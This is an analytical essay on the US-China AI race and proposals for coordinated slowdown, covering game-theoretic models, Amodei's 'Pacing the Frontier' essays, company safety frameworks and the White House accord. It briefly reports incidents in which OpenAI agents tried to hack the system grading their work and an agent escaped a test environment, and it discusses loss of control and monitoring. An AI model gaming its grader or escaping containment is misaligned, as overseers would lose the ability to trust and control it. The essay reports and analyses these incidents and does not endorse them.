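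Even if the United States avoids a war, an AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely an escape is overall, but they think the first assumption makes it more likely. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to adapt safety methods that worked on weaker systems.

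The third danger is that the United States could beat China and keep the AI under control, but lose the liberal democracy it was trying to protect. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A racing project would also have to be fast and secret, so the public would have little say in it.

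The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions in full, as Aschenbrenner seems to. It is weakest on the first of the three escapes. Katzke and Futerman say that if China is unaware, the United States has no reason to race. But an American government that expected China to become aware in three years might hurry to finish before then, while nobody was ready to attack. This case is realistic, because Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. Hurrying would still leave the dangers of losing control and of a coup.

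### How much trust restraint would take

Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two figures, but this is the order that fits their text.)

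Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. That is why they think a treaty could survive imperfect inspections.

However, the result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone:

| Points for racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
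|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Katzke and Futerman set the figure at 2 because they expect a lone racer to face war, an uncontrollable AI or a coup. A government confident in its engineers would set it far higher and might conclude that it was in a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides therefore disagree more about the danger of winning the race than about game theory.

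*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote it, as did Leonard Dung, who also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk. A fairly small group of people writes much of this literature, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

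### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing in October 2026, start from a weaker assumption than Katzke and Futerman. They treat a decisive advantage as a possibility and still argue that a race would be dangerous in three ways.

The first risk is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A country that provokes an avoidable race may therefore bring about the defeat it feared.

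The second danger is war, which could start without a deliberate attack on a laboratory. Faster automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think, and some might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and such a system might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. A country might also not know that an enemy had hacked its forces, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. A race would also make a crisis in Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

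Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman about a deliberate first strike. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think this could change if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Loss of control is the third risk, and the only one that earlier arms races did not have. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes rivals less willing to work on it together. Rendall and colleagues also point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several builders decides what happens to everyone. If ten builders each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent. This problem exists whenever there are many builders, but a race gives each of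 them a motive to believe its system is safe.

They recommend something more modest than a worldwide ban. No state gains from a rival losing control of its AI, so even competitors have reason to share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country could likewise share alignment research without waiting for a treaty. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, however, safer technology can also make states more willing to deploy it.

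### How precautions become threats

The security dilemma, which Kreps used to argue for speed, can also explain how two countries might start a race that neither wants. Each country's precautions look like threats to the other, and each takes the other's response as proof that it was right to worry.

Chips are the clearest example in AI. The United States restricted chip sales to keep its lead. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, describes China as "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency" in the face of the American-led controls. An American official can then cite China's chip program as a reason for tighter controls. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up this policy rather than created it.

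In the purest form of the dilemma, both sides only want to be safe and each misreads the other, but Chinese officials may have understood American aims fairly well. According to Transformer, Biden's officials told Axios in private that stopping China from getting ahead in AI was behind everything they did. Katzke and Futerman think Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. Reassurances from Washington are unlikely to help much while its stated aim is to stay permanently ahead.

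Talk of an AI race can also be self-fulfilling. If each government believes the other is racing, both race, and the belief becomes true. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that an us-versus-them account of AI wins support from the American government but gives China a reason to join in. The British contributors to a set of Cambridge essays, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true.

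### Has American talk changed what China does?

There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has influenced China's behavior. The complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about the American plan's opening line is one person's account of a debate. China's push for chips is a response to export controls, which would have had much the same effect even if nobody in Washington had used the word "race". China's advice to AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States could be a reaction to the rhetoric or the controls, or an ordinary precaution against spying.

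The strongest evidence against the idea that talk alone can start a race is that China's main AI plan still does not mention AGI, though prominent Americans have been warning about an AI race with China since 2017. Nine years of warnings should probably have been enough to start one. But Chinese leaders may discount what American politicians and executives say, or they may be slow to react. A declared US government project to build superintelligence would be a far more serious provocation, and the government has not started one.

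The effect of race talk is easier to see in the United States than in China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Race talk has thus made it politically riskier for American politicians to propose the cooperation that might prevent a race.

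### "Then someone worse will win"

Critics of the counter-narrative object that a careful builder who stops may hand the lead to a reckless or tyrannical one. Katzke and Futerman themselves illustrate the objection with an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. A state that cared only about its survival would build.

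With these numbers, the United States should stop if it could get China's chance below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could do this. An American race would probably raise China's chance. They also note that a country can keep a general lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence, so restraint need not mean falling behind in everything.

Tegmark replies more simply that if nobody can control superintelligence, it makes no difference who builds it. But this works only if loss of control is close to certain. Suppose every builder has a 50 percent chance of losing control, and China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Someone who expects a Chinese superintelligence to bring permanent dictatorship will still want America to be first, because they see a 50 percent chance of a good outcome from an American one and no chance from a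 Chinese one. A commenter on Tegmark's post identified this as the crux, suggesting that people who worry most about AI risk tend to consider loss of control much more likely than eternal authoritarianism. The commenter guessed that Amodei believes the opposite.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

An agreement to stop is also hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a state won't let them see so much that its security suffers. Treaties therefore work best when a military technology is easy to distinguish from civilian ones and is not integrated into the rest of the economy.

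They concede that AI in general fails both tests, but argue that a superintelligence project would pass. It would need the largest data centers in the world, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

This is the least convincing part of their paper. American companies are pursuing superintelligence with the same general-purpose models they sell to the public, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product in the same building. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder. A halt might therefore be easier to verify for the next few years than for the next thirty, which is an argument for using it to buy time.

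### Still talking about a race

The terms "suicide race" and "Trojan horse race" keep the race metaphor that their inventors are attacking. Tegmark writes that if the United States fights China for AGI, "the only winners will be machines", and Rendall and colleagues end by warning that AI itself may win. A reader who remembers only part of this may become more convinced that there is a race, and may decide that China must not win it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

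The writers also disagree about whether there is a race to stop. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the race between the United States and China largely a fiction, while the pause letter treated the race among companies as a fact. Both can be right, because American companies are racing each other even if China's government is not. But the two claims call for different policies, restraint in what officials say and do about China in the first case and a law that binds all the American companies in the second.

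One reply is to drop the race metaphor, as the two law professors recommend in Lawfare. They argue that it rewards speed over caution and turns every policy choice into a zero-sum sprint. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted replacements that would encourage cooperation, but nothing since 2018 has become nearly as popular as "race". Grace's thin ice metaphor is probably the best candidate, since it shows the danger and the temptation to run without suggesting that anyone can win.

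### Critics who reject both stories

Some critics think the counter-narrative makes the same main mistake as the story it opposes, which is to assume that superintelligence is near. If it isn't, the race will lead to neither a decisive advantage nor an uncontrollable machine.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" with little scientific consensus behind it. According to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he thinks people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and let a small group of technologists decide the future. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end times. The AI Now Institute objects that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates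 about what AI is already doing to society.

O'Sullivan's complaint about inevitability applies more to the danger-and-race story than to Tegmark or Grace, who both insist that people can choose not to build AGI. The charge that both sides exaggerate how soon AGI could arrive applies to all of them. But a forecast can be correct even if it sounds like prophecy and suits the people who make it. The critics would need evidence that AI is far from superintelligence, and expert opinion has been shifting toward earlier arrival. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, though that won't persuade someone who distrusts forecasts.

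Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", accepts part of their point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he observes that no American car policy is about winning a "car race" against China. He thinks some people repeat the phrase "AI race" without asking what it commits them to, and that it makes sense mainly for those who expect AI that could destroy humanity or transform technology within a few years.

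The first premise of the counter-narrative holds even if the critics are right about superintelligence. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre argued that the real danger to each country was a rush by everyone to deploy unsafe AI, rather than falling behind. He was thinking mostly of military systems that fail in ordinary ways. A targeting system deployed in a hurry can kill people by mistake whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

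## The offer to slow down if rivals do too

A company that refuses to race makes the world safer only if its rivals also slow down, or at least don't take its place. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that the whole industry slow down together. Their proposals rely on conditional restraint, a willingness to slow down only if rivals do the same. Someone who believes most of the danger-and-race story can still make this offer, since they need to revise only the assumption that nothing will stop their rivals.

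### When slowing down pays

Suppose we and one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how many points we get for each pair of choices. The rival's points work the same way.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

We do better by matching whatever the rival does, so our best choice depends on how much we trust it to slow. Let p be the chance that it slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so slowing is better if p is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure with different numbers.

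If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does. Both sides then race and get 1 each, although both could have had 4 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Only the value of coming first alone has changed, and the winner-take-all premise is a claim about that value. People who think the winner gets everything will set it high, while those who expect the winner to lose control of its AI, or to gain only a few months of extra profit, will set it low and can reasonably offer to slow down.

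Even in the second game, both sides can keep holding back if they play it repeatedly, for instance with each new model. A company that races while its rival slows gains one extra point in that round. If the rival then stops trusting it, both get 1 point in every later round instead of 4. Cheating therefore lowers a company's expected total as long as the chance of another round is above one quarter. But a decisive strategic advantage or a catastrophe would end the game after one round. A company also risks much less by cheating if it can hide it.

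A law can get rivals to slow down even if they don't trust each other. If the government takes 2 points from anyone who races, the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3 and the payoff for racing together falls from 1 to −1, so slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law while refusing to slow down without one.

An offer to slow down if rivals do too is weak evidence that a company is sincere. In both games, a company gains when its rival slows down, even if it plans to keep racing, so it would make the offer whether or not it meant to honor it. We learn more from what the company gives up without waiting for its rivals and from what it lets outsiders check.

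### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies wrote conditions about their rivals into their safety rules well before 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it requires. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause was still in the framework after the hacking incidents of 2026, when The Rundown AI described it.

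Anthropic has broadened its condition over time. Its first responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It would then admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if it both considered itself to be leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

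Google DeepMind included a more general condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic defended its 2024 clause by arguing that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic's own model would add little to it. This is fairly convincing for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company's safeguards prevent much less harm. The argument is far less convincing for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system is another chance of an accident. If two companies each run an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one accident is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one company alone.

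Such clauses can also spread carelessness, since one reckless release could let every other company relax. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the reckless company limits this, but OpenAI could keep that promise and still be much less careful than before. The 2026 proposals reverse the condition, so each company becomes more careful because the others do.

### The July letter and Amodei's change of mind

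On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,134 signatories included staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down together makes sense if companies are in the first game and lack confidence in each other.

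OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on September 6, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer", Axios reported. He wanted common requirements to determine when companies could continue scaling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

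Six days later, Dario Amodei used the letter's name for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In June he already wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but he had not asked for a general slowdown.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, the feedback that could lead to an intelligence explosion. He says it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He thinks more capable agents that were equally misaligned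 could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

Amodei still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. This is a good reason to prefer a later slowdown for alignment research, but Amodei also wants to give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and that time would have been useful in 2023 too.

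His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
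3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, giving outsiders access, but made the coordinated slowdown conditional on what others did. This order makes sense because a rival that can see inside Anthropic has better reason to believe that Anthropic is slowing down.

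Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without giving up the American lead. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also estimates that the lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies took an extra year or two while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would disappear. The plan therefore has its full benefit only if China slows down too, whether because of an agreement, a shortage of chips or a lack of new American models to copy. An agreement with China is the step Amodei seems least sure of.

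### A law with five principles

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, describes most of its provisions in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
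- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to let in the outside teams that Amodei proposed in September.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

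In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies could use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Parekh points out that the testing and pacing rules together come close to a license to train. This would be much stronger than the voluntary review in the 2026 executive order. Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence.

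The waiting period would slow an intelligence explosion, because a company that waits 90 days between models gives evaluators and rivals time to catch up. But three-month waits after two to four successive models would add up to the whole American lead over China. This calculation overstates the loss, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Even so, a law that applied only to American companies would reduce the lead.

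### What the companies did alone

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. An executive gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken some steps that required them to give up more.

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to at least January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next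 model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities staff.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. The difference is consistent with conditional restraint, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

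The delay may have cost Anthropic less than Amodei implied. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been relieved that there had been no security incident, but the rise doesn't suggest that they punish a company for waiting.

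OpenAI had slowed down earlier, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

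Both companies therefore slowed down without a promise from anyone else, which counts against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's followed accidents that gave it its own reasons to stop. They suggest that a company can pause for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence that it would give up its place in the race.

Rivals did not obviously follow. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis, who runs the company, had welcomed the first essay 11 weeks earlier. His welcome is compatible with DeepMind's announcement if he is waiting for a common rule, but his support had not yet led to a slowdown.

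### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

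Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A common measure would help companies tell whether a rival was keeping an agreement. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became more dangerous. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

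They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. On its own, that is an unconditional promise, like Altman's refusal in September to gamble with humanity. But they also argue that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a common measure is a start, but nobody could yet tell whether OpenAI was keeping to the proposal.

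### What Amodei keeps from the race story

Amodei's two essays treat the race among American companies very differently from the race with China.

| Premise | For other American companies | For China |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Kept, with more urgency | Kept |
| Someone will build it anyway | They will, but a law or agreement can set the pace | Mostly kept, though he thinks talks are worth trying |
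| Whoever is first decides the outcome | Weakened, since a company can influence the others from second place | Kept, since authoritarian states must not be first |
| We are more responsible | Kept, but outsiders should check | Kept |
| Our joining adds less risk than it removes | Kept for founding Anthropic, but not for going at full speed | Export controls should protect the lead so that companies can slow down |

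Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz reports that he also supports three bills on chips, because his plan relies on chip controls to keep China behind. Anthropic had already defended the controls in its paper on the United States and China, writing that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

This position is much more careful than "build it first". But if Chinese companies kept up despite the controls, Amodei would have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, and it isn't clear from the essays which matters more to him.

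### The charge that a slowdown helps China

Trump answered the first essay by repeating that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause because China would not join one. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump. He says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open models that the rest of the world builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

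Leavy's stronger point concerns open models. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI. Rules that require owners to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be very hard to apply to a model that anyone can copy, so American companies might stop releasing powerful open models while Chinese companies continued. This is mostly an argument about markets and influence, though, which gives American companies a reason to compete with Qwen but not to risk a catastrophe.

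Bessent's other point, that slowing down could make the United States lose the race to superintelligence, is the standard objection, and it holds if China keeps going and is close enough to catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. A lead of 6 to 12 months easily allows a 14-day wait or a six-week delay, but not a two-year slowdown. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against nearly everything companies have done so far.

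David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A speed limit would tend to keep companies in their existing order, which suits whoever is ahead, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But the law would spare most startups because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a government that could block training runs could block Anthropic's. Sacks's charge is a reason for lawmakers to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that rules are unnecessary.

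### The charge that it asks too little

Many people who share Amodei's fears think he isn't slowing down nearly enough. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

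Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, copying those standards would not make the other companies safe, and Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence would still push them to go faster. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk very small, but someone who expects it to stay large will not think a few extra weeks per model are enough.

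Enforcement is another weakness. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects to voluntary evaluators, pointing out that bank regulators are effective only because the government threatens serious penalties. In the game, a penalty can make slowing down worthwhile even for companies that don't trust each other, which supports his point. Amodei largely answers this objection in his second essay by asking for government power to block training, but Congress has not passed such a law.

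Anthropic has also defended its refusal to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is probably true when several companies are only months apart. But each company can make the same argument, and if they all wait for the others, nobody slows down. Anthropic would be more convincing if it said which rivals would have to stop, for how long and with what proof, and promised to stop if they did.

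The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's June essay for relying on an alliance of democracies. It argues that risks this large need rules that extend beyond one coalition, and proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on experience with arms control. Amodei's third step in September moved in this direction by including authoritarian governments. But he gives no other country a say in the rules, and governments are more likely to keep an agreement they helped to write.

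### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having companies police themselves.

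Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and he credited Trump. The accord does not call for a slowdown, but it could make a later one easier, because outside evaluators might one day check whether companies had slowed down as agreed.

As of early December the accord was still voluntary. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the accord's text refers vaguely to future laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a broad AI bill. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

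### Talks with China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety, but they have not publicly discussed how fast to develop AI. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should always stay under human control.

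Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. None of these announcements commits either country to slowing down. An incident channel could still help, because a government that learns promptly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

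A deal to slow down would be harder to reach because Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during the talks. Chinese companies would have to slow down while behind American ones and short of chips. Suppose this makes mutual restraint worth only 2 points to China instead of 4, while racing alone is still worth 3. China would then do better by racing whatever the United States did, even if it trusted the American promise completely. The United States would have to add something worth more than one point to China, such as a share of AI's benefits or a gradual easing of the controls in return for inspections.
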